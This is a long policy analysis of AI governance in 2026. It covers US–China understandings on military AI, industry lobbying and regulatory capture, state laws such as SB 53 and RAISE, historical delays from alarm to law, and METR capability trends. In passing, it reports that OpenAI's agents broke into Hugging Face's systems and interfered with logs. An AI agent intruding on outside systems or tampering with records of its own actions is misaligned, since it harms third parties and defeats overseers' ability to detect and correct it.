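Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement in November 2024, which both governments put in writing, that humans and not AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more decisions, but TechRadar's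 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither side has explained what counts as a major military action or how anyone would check. Earlier talks are not encouraging. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes how governments discussed autonomous weapons for eight years, found almost no common ground and barely managed to agree on ten more days of meetings.

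Trump expressed both fears on 20 November. He said that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was new, since he had long said that regulation would help China, but he gave no details. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying at the same press conference, "But whoever wins SI wins." Vladimir Putin similarly predicted in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world.

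Bessent said that human control of weapons had "nothing to do with competition", and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Governments can agree to limit one danger while they continue to compete, as they did when they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but continued them underground. But this approach leaves out what plans for a global compute limit need most, which is restraint of the competition itself.

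Chinese officials also spoke of a shared danger. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The United States had tightened its chip rules three days before the meeting, and China was threatening countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* suggests that Beijing was warm partly to prevent more export controls. Xi may well worry about losing control of AI, but he had a reason to sound cooperative either way.

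By the end of November neither government had announced a formal session of the dialogue, apart from the leaders' meeting. Bessent had set out a modest agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allowed. In his view, China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. That is the kind of unstable balance that Sears thought would favour national fears.

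Even the incident channel depends on state capacity. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share, and would probably need technical staff to do it. In early December, the United States still had no federal law requiring frontier developers to report such incidents. OpenAI was slow to trace the July attack to its own agents, so if they had hit a Chinese hospital instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have known before Washington did.

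## How far can the AI industry block or shape regulation?

A law requiring American AI developers to report incidents would have to pass despite the developers' lobbying. Companies can press for changes to a bill, pay for campaigns against its sponsors, and supply the technical knowledge that officials need to write it. Much of this is legal, and some of it is useful, so people planning AI policy need a way to distinguish ordinary influence from influence that would defeat their plans.

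### Telling capture from expertise

Lobbying is an attempt to persuade officials, whether or not it works. Officials rely on industry expertise when they use companies' knowledge because few other people have it. Regulatory capture means steering regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. This excludes bad laws that companies had no part in and good laws that they asked for.

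Their definition suggests a test with three questions:

1. Is the policy worse for the public than a realistic alternative?
2. Would officials have chosen something else without the industry's influence?
3. Could officials check what companies told them, and did they hear from people with other interests?

If the answer to the first two questions is yes, the policy is captured. The third question distinguishes honest reliance on expertise from a dependence that could turn into capture. The Federal Aviation Administration would have done badly on the third question when Boeing misled the agency's staff about the 737 MAX.

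The first question causes most of the arguments. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and someone who puts innovation first may welcome a weak law that someone else calls captured. *Reverse regulatory capture*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, describes how companies can also use the accusation, opposing a new regulator by warning that their industry would capture it.

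### What the experts saw

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to two current or former congressional staffers, five researchers, and ten people or groups from think tanks, advocacy organisations and a foundation, four of them in Europe. The table lists the four channels of influence that came up most often.

| Channel | Interviews | How it works |
|---|---|---|
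| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and remedies officials discuss, for instance by warning that rules would help China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials privately, at events and over dinner |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund laboratories, lend computing power and promote scholars who already agree with them |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about their models or release only flattering ones |

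Most of the experts who discussed the content of policy worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using AI policy against competitors, although that is what many people in the AI debate mean by regulatory capture. Most did not think American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured yet.

The study is useful for identifying the channels of influence but not for judging how strong each one is. The sample was small and not random, and Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The numbers are counts of how many interviews treated a channel as important, not how far it changed any policy. Only four experts called donations and gifts an important channel, but the interviews took place in early 2024, before the industry's super PACs existed.

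*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests and proposed rules about AI to test whether companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the idea that companies control regulators through written comments, but it doesn't show what they achieve in private meetings.

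Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They searched news articles about large AI events for signs of corporate influence. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they found 27 established patterns, and the techniques resemble those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News reports can show that companies use a technique, but they seldom show what officials would have done otherwise, which is the second question of the test.

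### Spending on lobbyists

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each set a company record for federal lobbying between July and September 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) lists $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, a total of $5.79 million. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at $7.5 million. The two totals differ because Nvidia reports under a tax-law definition of lobbying and the other two companies don't.

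The Financial Times reported that Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of the year and OpenAI spent $2.22 million. Over the first nine months, filings from Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia total about $15.4 million, including $6.04 million from Nvidia. This total is more than Congress gives CAISI each year to test AI models.

Larger technology companies have been lobbying for longer. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists early in 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

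Some of the increase in lobbying spending was defensive. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) describes a scramble to negotiate after the Commerce Department's export controls took Anthropic's models offline in June. Companies also lobby on issues that have little to do with safety, such as government contracts and copyright.

Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute and a critic of the industry, told the Financial Times that the government had sent companies mild signals instead of enforceable rules because of lobbying. She may be right, but President Trump opposed regulation anyway, so lobbyists were often asking for what he already wanted. In Europe, technology companies spend €151 million a year lobbying the EU and employ the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the European Parliament's 720 members, according to taz's *Stark steigende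 Lobbyausgaben*. The EU still passed its AI Act, though it later postponed part of it.

### Super PACs in the midterms

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. AI money funded two rival super PAC networks in 2026. Leading the Future (2025) said it would support candidates who favoured a "consistent national regulatory framework", which in practice meant light federal rules in place of state laws. Public First backed candidates who wanted stricter oversight. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the results shortly after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

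| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Andreessen Horowitz (a venture capital firm), OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's win rate of 85 per cent is a poor measure of its influence, because the group backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. They included Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that two committees linked to the network had spent $4.8 million on her.

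The network's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the state's RAISE Act. The network spent $8 million against him in a Democratic primary for Congress in June, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. One primary isn't enough evidence to tell whether the attack ads made the difference.

The ads may have influenced politicians who weren't on the ballot, since anyone thinking of sponsoring an AI bill now knows that doing so could attract $8 million of hostile ads. But the Bores campaign also hurt the industry. Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million after strong objections from OpenAI employees. Two other politicians who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in the House with Public First's help.

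The two networks put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Funding a candidate did not guarantee that candidate's loyalty. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation.

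But the industry doesn't need a loyal majority to stop a bill. "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," Leading the Future's spokesman said after the election. His side therefore needs only 41 senators to block it.

### How state bills changed

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow safety plans, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a violation caused serious harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill.

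Anthropic asked for amendments to California's SB 1047. Legislators then dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue developers that had not yet caused harm. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

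It is hard to say whether the veto was regulatory capture. Newsom's objection was reasonable, independent academics shared it, and several Democratic members of Congress had also asked him to reject the bill. But one prominent academic opponent, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had a tie to the industry, because Andreessen Horowitz had invested in a company she founded. This doesn't show that the investment influenced her, since companies often support people who already agree with them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that readers should at least know about such ties when academics advise governments.

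Newsom asked Li and other experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it legally protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill. New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change after the legislature passed it. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) recounts that Leading the Future called the act an example of the "patchwork" of state laws that it said would help China. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law.

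| | Stronger version | What became law |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047: safety duties, audits and a shutdown capability | SB 53: published plans and incident reports |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost for a first serious violation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| New York | RAISE as passed: no release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | RAISE as amended: published plans and incident reports |
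| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The industry shaped California's and New York's laws much more than it blocked them. In both states, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million for a model that cost $100 million in computing power. New York also dropped its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the duty that came closest to licensing. But the laws still require frontier developers to publish safety plans, which no American state had required before.

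OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 813, another California bill. As introduced in 2025, it would have had the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. Such a scheme could bring in expertise that the state lacks, but it could also lead to what Wei and colleagues call private regulator capture, in which companies influence the auditor instead of the government.

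### The fight over preemption

Companies have tried harder to replace state laws than to weaken them one at a time. They seek federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. A developer that sells one model across the country has a legitimate reason to want this, since it would rather not follow 50 sets of rules. But Wei and colleagues list a poor federal policy that displaces state policies as one possible result of regulatory capture. Preemption should therefore be judged by whether the federal rules are as strong as the state rules they replace.

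The AI industry has so far mostly failed to get the federal government to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That autumn an affiliate of Leading the Future announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal standard, but Congress again declined to act. In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, though the order can't cancel those laws by itself. National Law Review considers it much less likely that Congress will override state laws now that Democrats are about to control it, because Democrats generally want federal rules to be a minimum that states may exceed.

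Preempting state laws was harder for the companies because Congress had to pass a bill. Bills can die at many stages, which usually protects the industry but this time protected the state laws.

### The Senate forums and Nvidia's chips

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" to educate senators. Union leaders and civil rights advocates attended as well as technology executives, but the public could not watch the discussions or check what the executives said. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the resulting report emphasised new funding for AI and contained little about guardrails. They had objected to the format at the time, so they aren't neutral.

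Schumer himself attributes the lack of legislation to Republicans walking away from negotiations. Both accounts could be partly right, and it is difficult to judge between them without a public record. Microsoft had by then hired Schumer's top aide, and it was the only company with two representatives at the first forum, according to one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees.

Nvidia's campaign to sell its H200 chips in China looks more like regulatory capture. Export controls were costing the company an estimated $50 billion in sales, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Its lobbying budget rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025. Infobae puts the 2025 figure at $6 million, which is still only about one dollar for every $8,000 in lost sales. Chief executive Jensen Huang also met Trump several times. Trump relaxed the controls in July 2025 and allowed H200 sales in December.

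The second question of the test is fairly easy to answer here, because the government had been blocking such sales and changed its policy after months of lobbying. But Trump also wanted the government to receive 25 per cent of the revenue, and that may have mattered as much as Huang's persuasion. The first question is contested. Supporters say the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while critics say they give a rival what it lacks most, computing power.

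The White House also influenced Nvidia. When Huang resigned during a scandal in November 2026, Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to take him back, which the directors did within 11 days. Lau and colleagues report that his return strengthened the push in Congress for tighter chip controls, so access to the president has not protected the company from legislators.

### When companies ask for rules

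Some companies have asked for stronger regulation. On 9 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

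One explanation is that these executives are sincerely worried. They had just watched their own models break into other organisations, and a company that fears a race has good reason to want rules that bind its rivals too. Anthropic has also spent money to support its position. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, part of the Public First network. That is about seven times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year.

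The other explanation is that regulation favours established companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it adds 0.5 per cent to a $1 billion training budget but 50 per cent to a $10 million one. This argument is weaker for the laws passed so far, since SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator partly because of the risk of capture, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

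Established companies could also benefit from regulation and safety agreements. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought large companies might want laws that codify what they already do, so that rivals have to bear the same costs. An agreement to slow down could also preserve the current ranking of companies. OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection so that competitors can share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Companies would probably need such protection for a genuine safety agreement, but it would also benefit a cartel. Evaluators who report to the government would make it easier to tell whether the companies were cooperating on safety or acting as a cartel.

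OpenAI's record gives reason for caution about relying on a company's support for regulation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the next year, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. In 2026 the company asked for mandatory rules while its president, Greg Brockman, was a leading donor to a group that fought them. Executives can honestly change their minds, and Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. Still, a government that built its plan on OpenAI's support in 2023 would have lost that support within about a year.

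Both explanations could be true, and sincere concern seems more plausible for Anthropic, which has spent heavily on candidates its competitors oppose. But companies have mostly supported audits, disclosure and outside evaluators, which let them keep developing AI. That support is weak evidence of how they would react to a regulator that could refuse them permission to do so.

### Which plans are most exposed?

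Few of the plans for state control of AI say how to overcome the industry's opposition. Plan A expects the leading companies to resist but assumes the government will act in the public interest. Kokotajlo's suggested limit on computing power for research might provoke less resistance, because companies could still serve paying customers. The MIRI draft accepts the industry's losses as a consequence of its plan. Harris and Harris would let investors share the returns from a national project, and the FRONTIER Act would give companies relief from some state laws in exchange for audits.

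Compute limits are the most vulnerable to being blocked. They would hurt chipmakers and cloud companies as well as AI developers, and Nvidia has already changed a president's mind about chips. If the limits were set by treaty, 34 senators could defeat it. Companies could also argue that any limit would help China, which would be hard to rebut until China has agreed to the same limit.

Licensing is easier to adopt than a treaty, but it is also easier for companies to shape. Opponents of a treaty have to block it once, whereas a licensed company can try to influence officials every time they write a standard, review a model or ask for a budget. The company would also know more about its own models than the officials did. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources as conditions that encourage regulatory capture, and frontier AI has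 all three. Hiring more testers, raising pay at the agency, publishing records of its meetings and funding researchers who don't depend on the industry would help.

Nationalization threatens AI companies' owners most directly, and they could fight it in court. But a government that feared a foreign rival could buy their cooperation with contracts and compensation, which a regulator can't offer. The companies' staff would then run much of the project, and officials would depend on them for advice on whether it was safe to continue. The industry might resist nationalization less than it would a compute limit, and still greatly influence what the government built.

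## How long does it take to get from alarm to law or treaty?

Companies that can't stop a law can often delay it, and delay alone may defeat a plan if AI changes faster than the rules. Enactment lag is only the first of three waits:

1. Alarm to adoption, which ends when a president signs a law or governments agree on a treaty.
2. Adoption to legal force. Treaties usually need a set number of ratifications, and many laws name a later starting date.
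3. Legal force to working enforcement, which ends when companies or governments have to obey the main duties and somebody is able to check.

The end of the second wait is easily confused with the end of the third. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that in EU law, "entry into force" often just starts a transition period, and regulators can't enforce a duty until a later "application" date.

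### Twelve cases

The table starts each case on the date when the danger became hard for the responsible governments to ignore. For thalidomide, that is the day Americans learned about the drug from a newspaper story, and for the Cuban missile crisis, it is the day of President Kennedy's televised speech.

| Alarm | Rule | Alarm to adoption | Adoption to legal force | Legal force to working enforcement |
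|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, July 1962 | US drug amendments, October 1962 | 3 months | None for new drugs | 4 months for new drug trials, about 20 years for older drugs |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Notification convention, September 1986 | 5 months | 1 month | No inspectors or penalties |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | US–Soviet hotline, June 1963 | 8 months | None | 10 weeks, when the link opened |
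| Cuban missile crisis | Test ban treaty, August 1963 | 9 months | 2 months | None, as both sides could already detect the banned tests |
| Cuban missile crisis | Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | 5 years 8 months | 20 months | About 2 years, to the first full inspection agreement |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Dodd–Frank Act, July 2010 | 22 months | 1 day for much of it | 5 years, until banks had to obey its limits on trading |
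| Bhopal gas leak, December 1984 | US right-to-know law, October 1986 | 22 months | None for much of it | 20 months, to the first factory reports |
| Ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 28 months | 15 months | 6 months, to the first limits |
| Halabja gas attack, March 1988 | Chemical Weapons Convention, January 1993 | 4 years 10 months | 4 years 3 months | 2 months to the first inspections, 26 years to destroy declared stocks |
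| Covid, March 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, May 2025 | 5 years 2 months | Not yet in force | Not yet |
| Sandy Hook school shooting, December 2012 | None: a bill on background checks failed in April 2013 | Never | – | – |
| Equifax data breach, September 2017 | No general federal law on data security in the next eight years | Never | – | – |

The ten rules that governments adopted took a median of 22 months from alarm to adoption. Nine of them included something to enforce or operate, and those took a median of about four years from alarm to a working rule, counting the Pandemic Agreement as unfinished.

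These medians make governments look too quick, because most people who compile such a list start with famous laws and work backwards to the disaster. Adding two failures, Sandy Hook and Equifax, raises the median wait for adoption to 25 months. If the list had ten failures and ten successes, one could say only that the median was longer than 5 years 8 months, because half the alarms would never have led to a rule. Nobody knows the true proportion of failures, since people forget many of them. Some failures are also hard to date. For example, governments rejected the Baruch Plan after Hiroshima but accepted a much weaker form of nuclear control 22 years later.

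The choice of starting date matters just as much, and people who say that governments can move fast usually count from the last alarm. The Montreal Protocol took 28 months from the discovery of the ozone hole, but 13 years from 1974, when two chemists first warned that industrial gases called CFCs could destroy ozone. The test ban took nine months from the Cuban missile crisis, but more than nine years from the 1954 American test that showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout.

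### A treaty in five months

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. Two days later, radiation set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation, and it admitted to an accident that evening.

On 5 May 1986, after the Chernobyl accident, the G7 leaders called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. Nine days later, Mikhail Gorbachev went on Soviet television and proposed a warning system. Experts wrote the text in Vienna in less than four weeks in July and August, and governments adopted it on 26 September. It entered into force a month later because it needed the consent of only three states.

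The experts could work quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on the subject in 1985. The convention also required little of governments. They must notify others of an accident that could send harmful radiation across a border, but can build and run their reactors as before. A government that hid such an accident would probably be found out anyway, as the Soviet Union had been.

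Rules on how countries run their reactors took much longer than the duty to report accidents, which took five months. Governments did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until June 1994, eight years after the accident, and it came into force in October 1996. Its duties were modest, and it relied on countries reviewing each other's reports. A treaty on reporting AI incidents might also come quickly, but it would be harder to police, because governments have no equivalent of a radiation detector for AI incidents in other countries. Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents in July only because they were breaking into its own systems.

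### Chemical weapons, 1915 to 2023

The German army released chlorine gas at Ypres in Belgium on 22 April 1915. An international declaration of 1899 already banned shells designed to spread poison gas, but the Germans used cylinders. Governments took ten years to agree on the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. Countries could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to use them in retaliation. The protocol had no inspectors. Italy was a party to it but used mustard gas in Ethiopia from 1935.

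A ban on the weapons themselves depended on inspections, and negotiators made slow progress on these through the 1980s. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections at short notice almost anywhere. The Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, and American officials then began to worry about inspectors visiting their own secret sites. Iraq used gas against Iranian troops for years, and in March 1988 it gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands. The attack added urgency, but the end of the Cold War probably did more to make an agreement possible. In January 1993, 130 countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention.

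The Chemical Weapons Convention could take effect only 180 days after 65 countries had ratified it. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, and the US Senate gave its approval five days before the convention took effect in April 1997. Officials in The Hague had spent the four-year wait training inspectors and writing procedures, so the first inspections took place within about two months. But countries with large stocks missed the 2007 deadline for destroying them, and the United States did not finish until July 2023, 108 years after the gas attack at Ypres.

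### What made some cases faster

The laws that passed soonest after an alarm were mostly written before it. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since December 1959, and by June 1962 other senators had weakened his bill. On 15 July the Washington Post reported how Frances Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market. Congress passed a stronger bill less than three months later, 34 months after the first hearing.

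The draft also determined what the law said. Thalidomide worked as a sedative but was unsafe, yet the most important new rule required companies to prove that a drug worked, because Kefauver's bill had already addressed effectiveness. Enforcing the rule for older drugs was slow. In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review more than 3,000 products already on sale, and the agency was still finishing the job in 1984. It found about 1,000 of them ineffective.

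A deal is easier to reach when few governments have to agree. The hotline needed only two, and the test ban needed three. Those three settled the text of the ban in Moscow in less than two weeks in July 1963, although they had been negotiating on and off since 1958. The Pandemic Agreement involves many more governments and is still incomplete. WHO records that its members adopted it on 20 May 2025, but they did so by leaving out an annex on sharing dangerous viruses and the vaccines made from them. According to The Straits Times' *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026), African countries want guaranteed access to those products, while European countries fear that compulsory sharing would discourage research. Countries can't start ratifying the agreement until they finish the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it before it takes effect.

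Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired a review of the Covid response, said in May 2026 that the treaty could still be two to three years away. That would mean 2028 or 2029, eight or nine years after the pandemic began. Negotiators hadn't finished the annex by November, when WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as their target.

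Agreement is easier when substitutes are available. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, backed international limits in 1986, when it expected to have replacements to sell. The Montreal Protocol at first required rich countries to cut CFCs by only about half over a decade. But it let a two-thirds majority tighten the limits for every member without new ratifications, and by 1992 the members had agreed to stop nearly all production in rich countries by 1996. A treaty with modest initial limits can therefore catch up with a growing danger if its members can tighten those limits quickly.

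Cheap verification saves time too. The test ban needed no inspectors, whereas inspections held up the chemical weapons treaty for years.

By these measures, a duty to report AI incidents could pass fairly quickly. Legislators have several drafts, one country can act alone, and companies lose little by complying. There is also a draft of a global compute limit, and only two governments' agreement is indispensable. But companies have no good substitute for advanced chips, and some of the verification technology doesn't exist yet, so a compute limit looks more like the Chemical Weapons Convention than the test ban.

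### The first AI laws

Two laws show how long legislators have taken over AI so far.

| Stage | EU AI Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | April 2021 | January 2025 |
| Final text published or signed | July 2024 | July 2026 |
| In force | August 2024 | January 2027 |
| Main checks on frontier developers | Power to fine them from August 2026 | Yearly audits from January 2028 |
| Last stage | High-risk duties, December 2027 and August 2028 | First state report on incidents, by January 2029 |

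The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the European Parliament and the EU's member governments added the chapter on general-purpose models later. ChatGPT's release is a reasonable starting point for timing that chapter, because the chatbot's unexpected capabilities showed legislators what the original proposal had missed. From that release, it took 19 months for the law to be published, 32 for the first duties on developers of general-purpose models to apply, and 44 for the power to fine them to take effect. Europe was relatively quick because it already had a bill in progress.

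Most of the delay since then has come in the third interval. The law's strictest duties for AI systems concern "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Companies were supposed to use technical standards to show that they complied. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the Commission asked two bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* adds that member states were slow to name the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

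In November 2025 the Commission proposed a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have applied. It took eight months to get from proposal to legal force, compared with 39 for the AI Act. A short amendment is easier to pass than a whole regulation, but the difference also suggests that legislators can act quickly when industry wants them to.

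Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) is less dismissive, noting that much of the AI Act already applies and that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to enforce the duties without them or pass another law. High-risk duties now apply in full from August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal.

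Illinois moved faster, with its bill introduced on 24 January 2025 and passed on 29 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began, so the attack cannot have influenced it. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the bill passed the House unanimously, lost only five votes in the Senate, and had the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* traces much of the text to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which gave the sponsors good models to copy.

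The Illinois law's main addition is a yearly audit by an independent firm, which no other state requires. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin on 1 January 2028. That is almost three years after the bill was introduced. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements because there are no agreed national standards. A lack of agreed standards also delayed the high-risk duties in Europe. For now, auditors in Illinois will mostly check whether a company follows its own safety plan. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, told local press that a company could do everything in its plan and still release something dangerous.

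The duty to report incidents within 72 hours might not have covered the July breach either. An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* generally requires a report only if an incident injures someone or results from a risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The breach did neither, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' interference with logs counted as deception that materially increased catastrophic risk.

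### How far AI moves in the meantime

METR tracks AI progress with a measure called the time horizon. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

*METR Time Horizons* (2026) reports that METR used to estimate that AI models' time horizon doubled every seven months, and calculates that recent models have improved about tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months. In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic each published estimated doubling times of about four months. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months.

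| Lag | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months, as for the Chernobyl convention | 1.6-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 64-fold |
| 49 months, the median from alarm to working rule | 128-fold | 4,900-fold |

Few trends this steep last four years, so the last row is not a forecast. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027. Even at that rate, models would improve elevenfold on this measure in the time legislators take to complete a typical law.

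The measurements are also shaky. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, which is 3.7 doublings, or between 15 and 26 months of progress. The range is so wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few to show where it fails.

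Time-horizon estimates also change when METR revises its methods. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, which raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting a statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. Regulators also can't count on having an up-to-date estimate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a model may be measured some time after its release or not at all.

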